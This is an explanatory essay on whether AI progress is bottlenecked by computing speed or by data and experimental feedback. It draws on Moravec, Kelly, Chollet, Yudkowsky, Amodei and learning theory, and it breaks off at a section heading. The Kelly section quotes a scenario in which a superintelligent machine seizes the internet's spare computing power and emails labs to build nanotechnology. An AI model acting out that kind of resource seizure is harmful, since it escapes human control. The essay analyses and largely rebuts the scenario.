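# Is intelligence limited more by computing speed or by data and feedback from the world?

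## What the question means and what counts as a bottleneck

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what limits its progress. Some expect more and faster chips to quickly yield much more capable systems. Others expect progress to depend on data that nobody has recorded yet and on experiments that can only run so fast, in which case faster thinking would soon stop helping. The answer affects whether AI could go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within months, or only over years or decades.

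Chess and medicine show how different the two situations can be. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind trained its program AlphaZero to play chess from nothing but the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), it played about 20 million games against itself in those four hours and 44 million in nine hours.

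A drug against ageing takes years to test. The planners of a trial of metformin, a diabetes medicine, estimated that they would have to treat and follow 3,000 people for five years, according to *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials*. The trial would count deaths and new cases of illnesses such as cancer, stroke and dementia, but it would not show how much longer people live, which could take decades to learn. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* notes that the field still lacks a universally accepted biomarker of ageing, a measurement that could show sooner whether a drug works.

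### Bottlenecks, complements and substitutes

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise output most while the other inputs stay fixed. You can find it by doubling each input alone and comparing the results. If output is $Y = F(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, the bottleneck is the $x_i$ for which $F(\dots, 2x_i, \dots)$ is highest. AlphaZero could play roughly twice as many games per hour with twice the chips, but doubling the chips used to analyse the metformin data would hardly shorten the five-year trial.

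Economists call the gain from a little more of one input its marginal return. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes applying this idea to intelligence, by which he means a general ability to solve problems across many fields. He wants people to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes.

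Suppose an air force has 100 planes and 150 pilots, and each plane needs one pilot. It can fly 100 missions at once. Doubling the pilots adds nothing. Doubling the planes raises the number of missions to 150, at which point pilots become the bottleneck. Planes and pilots are complements because having more of one makes the other more valuable. Two makes of plane that can fly the same missions are substitutes, since a shortage of one hardly matters if there are plenty of the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is near zero for planes and pilots and very large for the two makes of plane.

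Much of the dispute about AI is over where computation and data fall on that scale. The answer can differ between tasks and can change quickly. In Amodei's example, particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose among them, so more intelligence would not settle the matter this year, though it might speed up the building of a larger accelerator. He lists five kinds of limit, including the speed of the outside world and the need for data, and expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time.

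### How AI systems learn

Training a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, starts with pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to wait for feedback, but the supply of text can run short.

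Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces examples with trial and reward. AlphaZero began with random moves, played both sides of each game and received a score at the end. Training then adjusted its neural network to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1) and $v$ is the network's forecast of it. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds the probabilities that the network gives to each possible move, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the refined probabilities that a search through possible continuations produces. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ from growing too large. Reducing $l$ brings $v$ closer to $z$ and $\mathbf{p}$ closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Only $z$ provides information from outside the program's own calculations, and the rules of chess determine it as soon as the game ends.

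An RL environment is a simulated or software task in which a model can act, be scored and try again. The Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares these environments to video games that a model can play through perhaps billions of times. The tasks don't have to be games. For example, some companies have models rebuild existing software.

A trajectory is a step-by-step record of someone or something performing a task. A recording of an analyst building a spreadsheet is a trajectory, but the finished spreadsheet is not. The recording shows things that can't be learned from the finished file, such as what the analyst checked first.

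Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People are very sample-efficient. According to Transformer, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its robotaxis. Two techniques could reduce the need for recorded data. Synthetic data is training material produced by AI models or simulations, which in effect turns computation into data. In-context learning lets a model learn from the material in its input while it is in use, without changing its parameters.

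### Speed, computation, data and delay

"Computing speed" can mean two different things. Serial speed is how fast one chain of thought or calculation runs. Compute is the total amount of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with AI systems, however many machines share the work. Amodei is referring to serial speed when he estimates that AI systems read and write at 10 to 100 times the human rate. AlphaZero's training depended far more on total compute. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games in nine hours, which would have taken one chip about five years.

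That is also about the length of the metformin trial. Chess games can run side by side, so 5,000 chips can cut five years to a working day, but 5,000 trials run side by side would still take five years. Recruiting more people into one trial would help somewhat, because more of them would fall ill each year and the results would become statistically reliable sooner. But if a drug takes four years to affect the onset of dementia, a one-year trial can't detect the effect, however many people take part.

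Those four years are a feedback delay, the time between an action or experiment and the result that shows whether it worked. Delay and scarcity of data often occur together and are easy to confuse. A hospital may hold millions of old records that nobody has analysed, so data is plentiful and the wait for results is over. A new drug has no records yet, and researchers have to wait for them.

"More data" is ambiguous too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates three meanings:

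- Quantity is more data of a kind already held, such as further encyclopedia articles or more coding environments of the same difficulty.
- Quality is data that shows the same skill done better, for example an expert's worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. Filtering out poor material also raises quality.
- Coverage is data on skills that the existing data lack. A company with a vast library of text may have almost nothing on how to operate the machines in a factory.

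The three kinds of data shortage have different remedies. A developer whose data lacks coverage of factory work, for example, gains little from doubling the number of encyclopedia articles. A statement that AI has "run out of data" could refer to any of the three.

### Raw power against knowledge

The argument is about fifty years old. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec blamed AI's disappointing progress on weak machines. He estimated that a human nervous system processes 40 trillion bits per second, about a million times what a typical large computer at an AI laboratory could do. He compared the situation to early aviation, where designers without strong engines struggled over refinements that became much easier to study once planes could get off the ground: "With enough power anything will fly." He thought a million dollars would buy the missing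 power within ten years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he gave a later date, the 2020s, though by then he was forecasting cheap machines. He wanted bigger computers partly so that researchers could try out rival schemes and see which worked. In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (1976), the computer scientist John McCarthy doubted that existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times the power, and thought that existing computers might be enough if somebody programmed them well enough. He allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase.

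In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford argued that a program's performance comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from the power of its reasoning method. His group had built PUFF, which diagnosed lung disorders using 55 rules that engineers drew out of one physiologist. On 150 new cases, it agreed with expert diagnoses roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time. No textbook contained the rules, and Feigenbaum observed that experts know more than they are aware of knowing, so he called the acquisition of knowledge the bottleneck. Another program, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, its knowledge of one instrument would have left over 1.25 million candidate structures, and a faster computer would only have produced them sooner. Data from a second instrument, with a simple theory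 for interpreting it, cut the list to one.

AlphaZero makes it harder to separate the contributions of computation and knowledge. It examined about 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million and still won, because its network had learned which moves were worth examining. It had gained all of that knowledge through computation, in a setting where every game could be scored from the rules alone. PUFF's engineers had no such automatic check and had to consult the physiologist.

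### Three questions in one

"What limits intelligence?" can mean at least three things. One is what limits building a general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Another is what limits improving such a system once it exists, including improvements it makes to itself. A third is what limits its effect on the world, such as how soon it cures diseases or takes over ordinary jobs.

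The bottleneck can differ between building an AI, improving it and using it in the outside world. A lack of recorded examples of good research judgement might delay building an AI researcher for years, but matter less once that researcher can devise better learning methods. A system could also grow steadily more capable inside a data centre while the drugs it designs wait for trials. Transformer reports that both camps mostly accept delays in the outside world, such as perhaps 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. They disagree about building and improvement, and people who seem to contradict each other are sometimes answering different questions.

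In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes a position near the computation end. He has watched new abilities emerge from computational scale for a decade and sees no technical obstacle ahead as long as the resources keep coming. Forethought argues that missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research and would then slow, but not stop, a software intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems that improve AI software drive accelerating progress while the stock of chips grows little. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence at first, and expects intelligence to work around many of them later.

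The sceptics in Transformer's account see data and feedback as the main limit. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, holds that AI research consists of many skills that take real-world experience to learn, and that gathering the data for them will stretch any intelligence explosion over several more years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that models will need vast numbers of expert trajectories for every skill they learn. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop because safety and practical constraints slow each round of learning.

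## The argument that thinking cannot replace experiments

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium. He was answering people who expected a "Singularity", a burst of technological progress that would start once machines could improve themselves. Kelly agreed that a smarter-than-human machine was possible and could well exist by 2045, but he disagreed about what would happen the day after it appeared.

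In the scenario Kelly quotes, the machine takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours. A few hours later it has worked out how artificial proteins fold, and it emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology (machinery at the scale of molecules). Kelly himself predicted "not much" for the next day. He thought the scenario rested on confusing intelligence with work, and he used "thinkism" for the belief that someone clever enough can solve a problem just by thinking about it.

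### Kelly's three premises

Kelly's first premise is that much of the necessary data does not exist. A superhuman reader could go through all the scientific literature and still not know how the human body works, because nobody has yet run the experiments that would show it. "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data," he wrote. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

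Kelly's second premise is that experiments on living things take at least days to produce results, and often months or years. A fast thinker still has to wait for a cell's metabolism, and Kelly expected that defeating death would take many generations of experiments on living organisms.

The third premise is about simulation. Someone has to check a simulated cell against real cells, and Kelly argued that this checking happens at the real cells' pace, even though a computer could run the simulation much faster than a real cell lives.

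These premises make a good case against the two-day scenario, but they don't support everything Kelly concludes from them. He tells readers they need not worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes, yet he never estimates how many experiments remain or how many must be done in sequence. His premises are consistent with a cure for ageing arriving ten years after the machine or a hundred. He also accepts that AI will speed up science, and hopes it will do so significantly, so the disagreement is about how much.

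### Chollet's claim about the environment

Kelly had doubted that a superhuman mind would get quick results. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, went further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, doubting that a mind could become vastly superhuman by improving itself. He wrote that our environment, not our brain, is currently the bottleneck to our intelligence. Improving a brain alone would be like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, which doesn't raise output if everything else runs at the old pace.

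As evidence, Chollet argued that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with a language of fewer than 5,000 words, no writing and few intellectual challenges. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs today don't have proportionally exceptional achievements, and that science as a whole seems to progress at a steady rate even though it constantly builds better tools for doing science. In his judgement, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

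Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long argued that self-improving AI could advance explosively. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he objected that the evidence from IQ covers too narrow a range, since no genius has had a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than normal. He argued that the difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans is enormous, and that nobody would infer from the cleverest chimpanzee that no human could walk on the Moon.

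This reply refutes the inference from IQ, but the comparison with chimpanzees is also inconclusive. Humans reached the Moon only after accumulating knowledge and tools for thousands of years, and these are part of what Chollet means by the environment. The comparison shows that a better brain can make use of a richer environment, but not how quickly it could build one.

Yudkowsky's other main objection is about how much experience a mind needs. He grants that any mind needs some before it can handle a particular problem, but argues that it doesn't necessarily need a lot. If an AI learned to control an octopus's body in three days, its need for experience would hardly matter. His example of fast learning is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But in Go, as in AlphaZero's chess, the program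 gets feedback as soon as a game ends, so the example is weak evidence about a subject where each result takes six months.

The two men largely agree on the facts about the steady pace of science. Yudkowsky attributes this pace to the way human institutions work, and he wouldn't expect a single, well-coordinated AI to have the same trouble. The exchange contains little evidence for either explanation.

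### Does the data already exist?

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, disputes each of his premises. It answers the premise that the data don't exist with cases in which people had everything they needed but failed to put it together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but people took most of that time to develop them into microscopes and telescopes. Amodei gives a more recent example. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

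These discoveries do seem to have been held up by a lack of thought, or at least of attention. But someone picked these cases after the discoveries were made, and nobody knows what share of today's open problems resembles CRISPR and what share resembles particle physics, where the missing fact isn't in the existing literature. Kelly's premise can be true for ageing even if it is false for gene editing.

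*Think Twice* also argues that people need surprisingly little information to reach some conclusions. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which takes only about 168 bits to describe. But those participants had seen pictures of Napoleon before, so they only had to pick him out from the many faces they already remembered. The picture would have been useless for learning what an unfamiliar person looked like, and new science is often closer to that task.

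### Can experiments go faster?

Both critics give the most attention to the premise about calendar time. *Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experimentation: run each experiment faster, get more information out of it, run many at once, or choose better ones. Its best evidence is for running many at once. One robotic system tests 1,536 chemical compounds in a single cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. To make each experiment faster, the paper suggests building networks of chemicals that imitate a cell's processes but run more quickly. That idea is speculative, and someone would still have to check that the imitation behaves like a cell.

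Yudkowsky's earlier *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the subject more carefully. It describes time as an economic resource that he calls serial causal depth, the number of events that can happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Computers have far more of this resource than people do. If people had talked without a break for the last 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about $10^{12}$ remarks. A single processor from 2013 could run about $10^{14}$ steps in a day.

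Yudkowsky then asks which fields would benefit from the extra speed. Only the speed of human thought limits theoretical mathematics. High-energy physics and parts of astronomy depend on scarce instruments, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. He suspects that most fields are closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night. If the instruments were the bottleneck, he argues, nobody would leave them idle while the researchers slept.

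The test is clever, but it works badly for the subjects Kelly had in mind. Cells keep growing in an incubator overnight, and patients in a drug trial keep ageing, so a dark laboratory may still have several experiments running. The test therefore misses feedback delays, even though it can detect idle instruments.

Yudkowsky also considers how a small amount of slow work could hold back a great deal of fast work. He compares it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron in the reactor led to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6 percent of neutrons came late, from the further decay of short-lived fission products. The reaction would have died out without these late neutrons, so its output took two minutes to double. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied by the same factor on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of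 a second. Slow sensors and robotic hands might hold back a fast-thinking AI in a similar way.

Yudkowsky doubts that slow instruments would limit a fast-thinking AI for long. The AI would work hard on getting faster ones, just as a sensible investor puts money into whatever is holding everything else back. He asks readers to picture a civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, using every message to speed up the next one. To that civilisation, a four-day delivery might feel like a wait of thousands of years.

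Much of this optimism rests on Yudkowsky's claim that if an AI could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts protein structures, has since won its creators a Nobel Prize, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This is only moderate evidence against the claim, because Yudkowsky was imagining a superintelligence that would also do the design work afterwards. AlphaFold also learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it didn't succeed by thought alone.

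*Think Twice* weakens Kelly's premise about simulations but does not refute it. It concedes that people will need physical experiments to verify their models, but adds that once a model has passed its tests, anyone can run it as often and as fast as they like. Engineers, for example, no longer build trial bridges to test the law of gravity. Most of the delay from experiments comes early, while researchers are still working out which models to trust, and human biology is still at that stage for most purposes.

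### Amodei's five limits

Amodei's position lies between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days. He finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because data or social factors already set the pace. Instead, he lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take the time they take, and so do hardware, materials and conversations with people. Many experiments also have to follow one another, so a large project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.
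- Some problems need data that nobody has. In biology, Amodei says, the shortage is often one of quality. Researchers have plenty of measurements but few that isolate one effect from the 10,000 other things going on in a cell.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately buys only about ten more days of useful prediction.
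- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Clinical trials have legal requirements, and Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. He assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect such constraints even where they are inefficient.
- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

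Amodei accepts much of Kelly's argument. He writes that each experiment takes a certain amount of time and that researchers must repeat experiments an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. This is why he expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold rather than a hundredfold. But unlike Kelly, he expects intelligence to eventually find ways around most of these limits, the only exception being physical laws. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, build instruments to collect missing data, or improve the way clinical trials work.

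Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that Amodei underrates how much further AI would improve. In his essay, he seems to imagine a million AIs that are slightly smarter than the best humans and perhaps 100 times faster, and that stay at that level for five to ten years. One commenter saw no reason why progress should stop there, when AIs could become radically smarter, faster and more numerous. Another pointed to a footnote in which Amodei does expect AI to go on improving itself, but thinks that other limits would make the effect smaller than people imagine. This commenter doubted that anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided, given far more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic.

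Opinions also differ within Amodei's company. An Anthropic employee commenting on his essay estimated a 30 to 40 percent chance that, if powerful AI is built with roughly current methods, technologies such as nanotechnology and star-sized energy collectors would arrive within the five to ten years covered in the essay.

The objectors are right that nobody has shown the limits to be immovable, but that isn't much reason to expect them to move quickly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that a claim of sustained, extremely fast growth needs strong positive evidence, and that it isn't enough for the growth to be physically possible. The commenters mainly suggest that nanotechnology or humanlike robots would speed up experiments. Robots would reduce the time spent waiting for people to carry out the work, but they wouldn't make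 a mouse age faster. Nanotechnology might do more, but somebody would first have to develop it, probably with experiments at the old speed.

### A ten-year project

A simple example shows what is at stake. Suppose a research project contains four years of thinking and twelve experiments of six months each, and each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before. The total time is

$$T = \frac{H}{s} + n d$$

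where $H$ is the thinking time at human speed, $s$ is how many times faster the thinking runs, $n$ is the number of rounds of experiment and $d$ is the length of a round. With $H = 4$, $s = 1$, $n = 12$ and $d = 0.5$, the project takes ten years.

| Change to the project | Thinking (years) | Experiments (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.04 | 6 | 6.04 |
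| Only four rounds needed | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Both | 0.04 | 2 | 2.04 |

Thinking 100 times faster saves almost four years, but going faster still adds almost nothing, because even a mind that thought a million times faster would need six years. Choosing the experiments well enough to need only four rounds saves about as much by itself, and each further round avoided saves another six months. So intelligence may help more by reducing the number of rounds than by speeding up thought.

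However, speed can help the researchers make better choices. At 100 times human speed, they could do 80 years' worth of thinking, twenty times the original amount, in under ten months. If that extra thought reduces the project to four rounds, the project takes 2.8 years in total.

The same formula can be used to check two guesses in Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might go 50 times faster. If today's researchers instead got processors 1,000 times faster, he thinks progress would speed up at most fivefold. For a project that simply alternates between thinking and computing, a 50-fold speedup from faster brains means that thinking takes up about 98 percent of the time. Faster processors would then speed the project up by only about 2 percent. A fivefold speedup would require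 computing to take up about 80 percent of the time.

Both changes can produce large gains only if researchers reorganise their work when one input becomes plentiful. Yudkowsky expects sped-up researchers to do this by running smaller experiments that finish sooner. He is assuming that thinking can partly substitute for computation, while the formula treats $n$ and $d$ as fixed. He offers no measurements to support either guess.

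### When can researchers save a round?

The reason for running experiments in sequence matters, and sometimes it is only a lack of equipment. A laboratory that tests twelve unrelated compounds one at a time could test them all at once if it had more machines.

More often, the result of one experiment determines what the next one should be. Researchers can still save time if they can list the possible results in advance. Suppose each experiment has two possible outcomes. They could run the first experiment alongside both possible versions of the second and all four possible versions of the third. These seven experiments would give them the results of three rounds in six months. Four such batches would replace all twelve rounds, but would take 28 experiments instead of 12. Doing everything in a single batch would take 4,095.

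This method saves time by spending more money, so a richer or more automated laboratory can do more of it. It fails when the next experiment requires something the previous one produces, such as a new strain of mouse or a working instrument. It also fails when the result is one nobody thought to list. Kelly would probably say that experiments are meant to reveal such surprises.

The remaining option is to skip an experiment because its result is predictable. Amodei mentions a mild version, in which scientists learn more from a first round of experiments and so can focus the second on the key questions. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand, but gives no example. Skipping experiments is also risky unless the predictions are certain. If a team skips eight experiments and each prediction has an independent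 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is 43 percent. An error may go unnoticed until a later experiment fails, and the team may then have to run the experiments it skipped.

Thorstad gives a reason to think that rounds of experiments could become harder to save as a field matures. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, which leaves the harder ones for later. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded over forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. These figures measure cost, not time, and stricter rules could explain part of the fall. Still, if later discoveries need more experiments than earlier ones, a smarter researcher might have to save many rounds just to keep the old pace.

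Thinking therefore works best as a substitute for rounds of experiments when existing observations already narrow down the next result. Learning theory sets some mathematical limits on how far a given number of observations can narrow it down.

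## What learning theory says about scarce data

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is about how much a clever enough reader could learn from very little data. Stars brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern that encodes binary digits. The people of Earth, whose average IQ in the story is 140, receive about four million bits over a month and a half, and then nothing for ten years. During those years they develop theories, including one that the bits are a picture of objects in an unfamiliar kind of space. A second picture supports that theory, a third shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

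Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly from evidence, watching a webcam video of a falling apple, would already be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still rank Newton's older theory higher. Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can deduce, but thinks the limit is far above anything people have achieved.

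### The theoretical limit

Yudkowsky takes his limit from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for ideal prediction. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program that is $\ell$ bits long gets a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The predictor then discards every program whose output contradicts the data and lets the others vote by weight. The total weight behind the data $x$ is

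$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$ on some fixed computer $U$. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then $M(x1)/(M(x0)+M(x1))$. No real computer can carry out the recipe, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce the required output. It is useful as a ceiling on what any learner could do.

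One consequence is that a single new bit is expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose programs holding a share $q$ of the probability predict a 1, and the rest predict a 0. If a 1 arrives, which has probability $q$, the predictor discards a share $1-q$. If a 0 arrives, which has probability $1-q$, it discards a share $q$. The expected loss is

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

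and it reaches one half only when $q = \tfrac12$. A surprising bit can remove much more, but surprises are rare. With $q = 0.01$, a 1 would remove 99 percent of the probability, yet the expected loss is only about 2 percent.

Twenty bits that each halve the possibilities can therefore single out one hypothesis among about a million. Four million such bits could single out one among $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$, so Yudkowsky is right that the ceiling is very high.

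However, bits only help when the hypotheses disagree about them. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $d$:

$$P(h \mid d) = P(h)\,\frac{P(d \mid h)}{P(d)}$$

If the data are equally likely whichever hypothesis is true, the fraction equals 1 and the probability of $h$ doesn't change. For example, no one can learn the mass of the Moon from a billion coin tosses, even with perfect reasoning or a faster computer.

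### Three frames of an apple

In 2023 a computational physicist tested the apple claim in a LessWrong post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The physicist grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames. Two frames of a slightly rotating apple might be enough to work out that the image shows a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third would show that objects can accelerate. But once the apple's acceleration is clear, a twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

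The main objection is that the video contains almost no evidence about gravity as a force between masses. In Newton's theory, two apples attract each other, but nobody could see this in a video of them falling side by side. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart in empty space would each drift only about 1.3 billionths of a metre toward the other in ten seconds. The post's figure is about ten times too small, but the claim still fails with the correct one. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. When Henry Cavendish measured this attraction in the eighteenth century, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

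Many other explanations fit the frames equally well. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton is even harder to obtain, since it came from tiny discrepancies in Mercury's orbit and from starlight that the Sun bends by about a thousandth of a degree. The post also includes pictures of an apple and of grass that turn out to be computer graphics, whose code contains neither theory of gravity.

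One commenter replied that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory for someone who already knows the mathematics of curved spaces. Both theories predict nearly the same motion for a falling apple, so a superintelligence might have no reason to treat Newton's as the default. The physicist conceded that relativity looks natural to someone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but said that three frames of an apple don't contain that knowledge. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim.

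Another commenter argued that an image might contain more than enough data to identify the known laws of physics, since the laws might fit into less than a kilobyte of code and an image can hold a couple of megabytes. A third pointed out that the laws are only a small part of the explanation, because a full hypothesis must also describe a camera, a planet and an apple, and connect them all to the pixels. A perfect reasoner might prefer stranger laws if they made that connection simpler.

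Another problem with the reply about megabytes is that an image's size doesn't measure how much evidence it contains about gravity. Most of the pixels record the apple's colour and the light that day, which fit both theories of gravity equally well. Yudkowsky's claim is trivially true on its weakest reading, because Solomonoff induction gives general relativity some weight before the first frame arrives. On any reading that requires the frames to supply the evidence, the physicist has the better argument. This doesn't refute the broader claim that people waste most of the evidence they have, because nothing in the post measures how much a better reasoner could get from the data that scientists already hold.

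### How many examples are enough?

Practical learners can't consider every program, so learning theory often starts with a finite list of hypotheses, $H$. The learner sees $m$ random examples and picks any hypothesis that fits them all. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) gives the standard bound on how many examples are enough:

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

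Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable error rate on new cases, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it.

The proof starts with a hypothesis that is wrong more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. Such a hypothesis fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and fits all $m$ with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such hypotheses, so the chance that at least one fits all $m$ examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

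Suppose the list holds $2^{100}$ hypotheses, about a million trillion trillion, and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$. Then

$$m \ge 100\,(69.3 + 4.6) \approx 7{,}400$$

Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 69 to the number of examples needed, but cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies that number by ten.

The bound assumes that one of the hypotheses on the list is true. Without this assumption, the learner can only look for the hypothesis with the fewest errors, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of lecture notes, gives $\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$ as a sufficient number of examples. With the same figures, this is about 1.5 million, roughly 200 times as many as before. The examples must also come from the same source as the cases the learner will face later, so data from seven thousand mice don't satisfy the bound for people.

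Thinking can reduce the number of examples a learner needs if it helps the learner decide in advance which hypotheses to favour. If each hypothesis $h$ has a starting weight $P(h)$, as in Solomonoff induction, the same proof works with $\ln(1/P(h))$ in place of $\ln|H|$. If a hypothesis with weight $2^{-20}$ fits the data, about 1,850 examples are enough to trust it. The saving depends on giving the right hypothesis a high weight before the new data arrive. A researcher who gives it too low a weight can need more examples than one who weights every hypothesis equally.

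### When the data are there but the calculation isn't

The bound leaves out the computing time needed to find a hypothesis that fits. A computer that checked a billion hypotheses per second would need about 40 trillion years to check all $2^{100}$. A faster method often exists, but for some problems nobody has found one.

A panel has 1,000 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of certain secret switches are on. Each example shows a random setting of all the switches and whether the lamp was lit. If the lamp is reliable, a computer can use ordinary algebra to find the secret switches in an instant from slightly more than 1,000 examples.

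Now suppose the lamp gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. This is the problem of learning parity with noise. According to *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024), a number of examples proportional to the number of switches, $n$, is still enough in principle. But the algebra fails because it combines many examples, and their errors accumulate. The obvious alternative is to try every possible set of switches and keep the one that fits best. According to *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024), this takes about $n2^n$ steps, which is more than $10^{300}$ for 1,000 switches.

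More data can reduce the computation needed. The algorithm in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* uses far more examples than the minimum to find small groups that combine into a useful equation without accumulating too much error. Its running time and number of examples both grow as $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, which is better than $2^n$ but still impractical for large panels. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, although researchers often assume so.

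Memory can also limit learning, even when the examples contain no errors. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016) proves that a learner of parity functions on $n$ bits needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with $n$ if it has less than about $n^2/20$ bits of memory. So a learner that seems to be short of data may be short of computation or memory instead. Computation and data can partly replace each other in such cases, as the optimistic argument about computing power requires. But replacing a little of one can take a great deal of the other, and extra computation helps only if the examples contain enough information to determine the answer.

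### What choosing your own experiments buys

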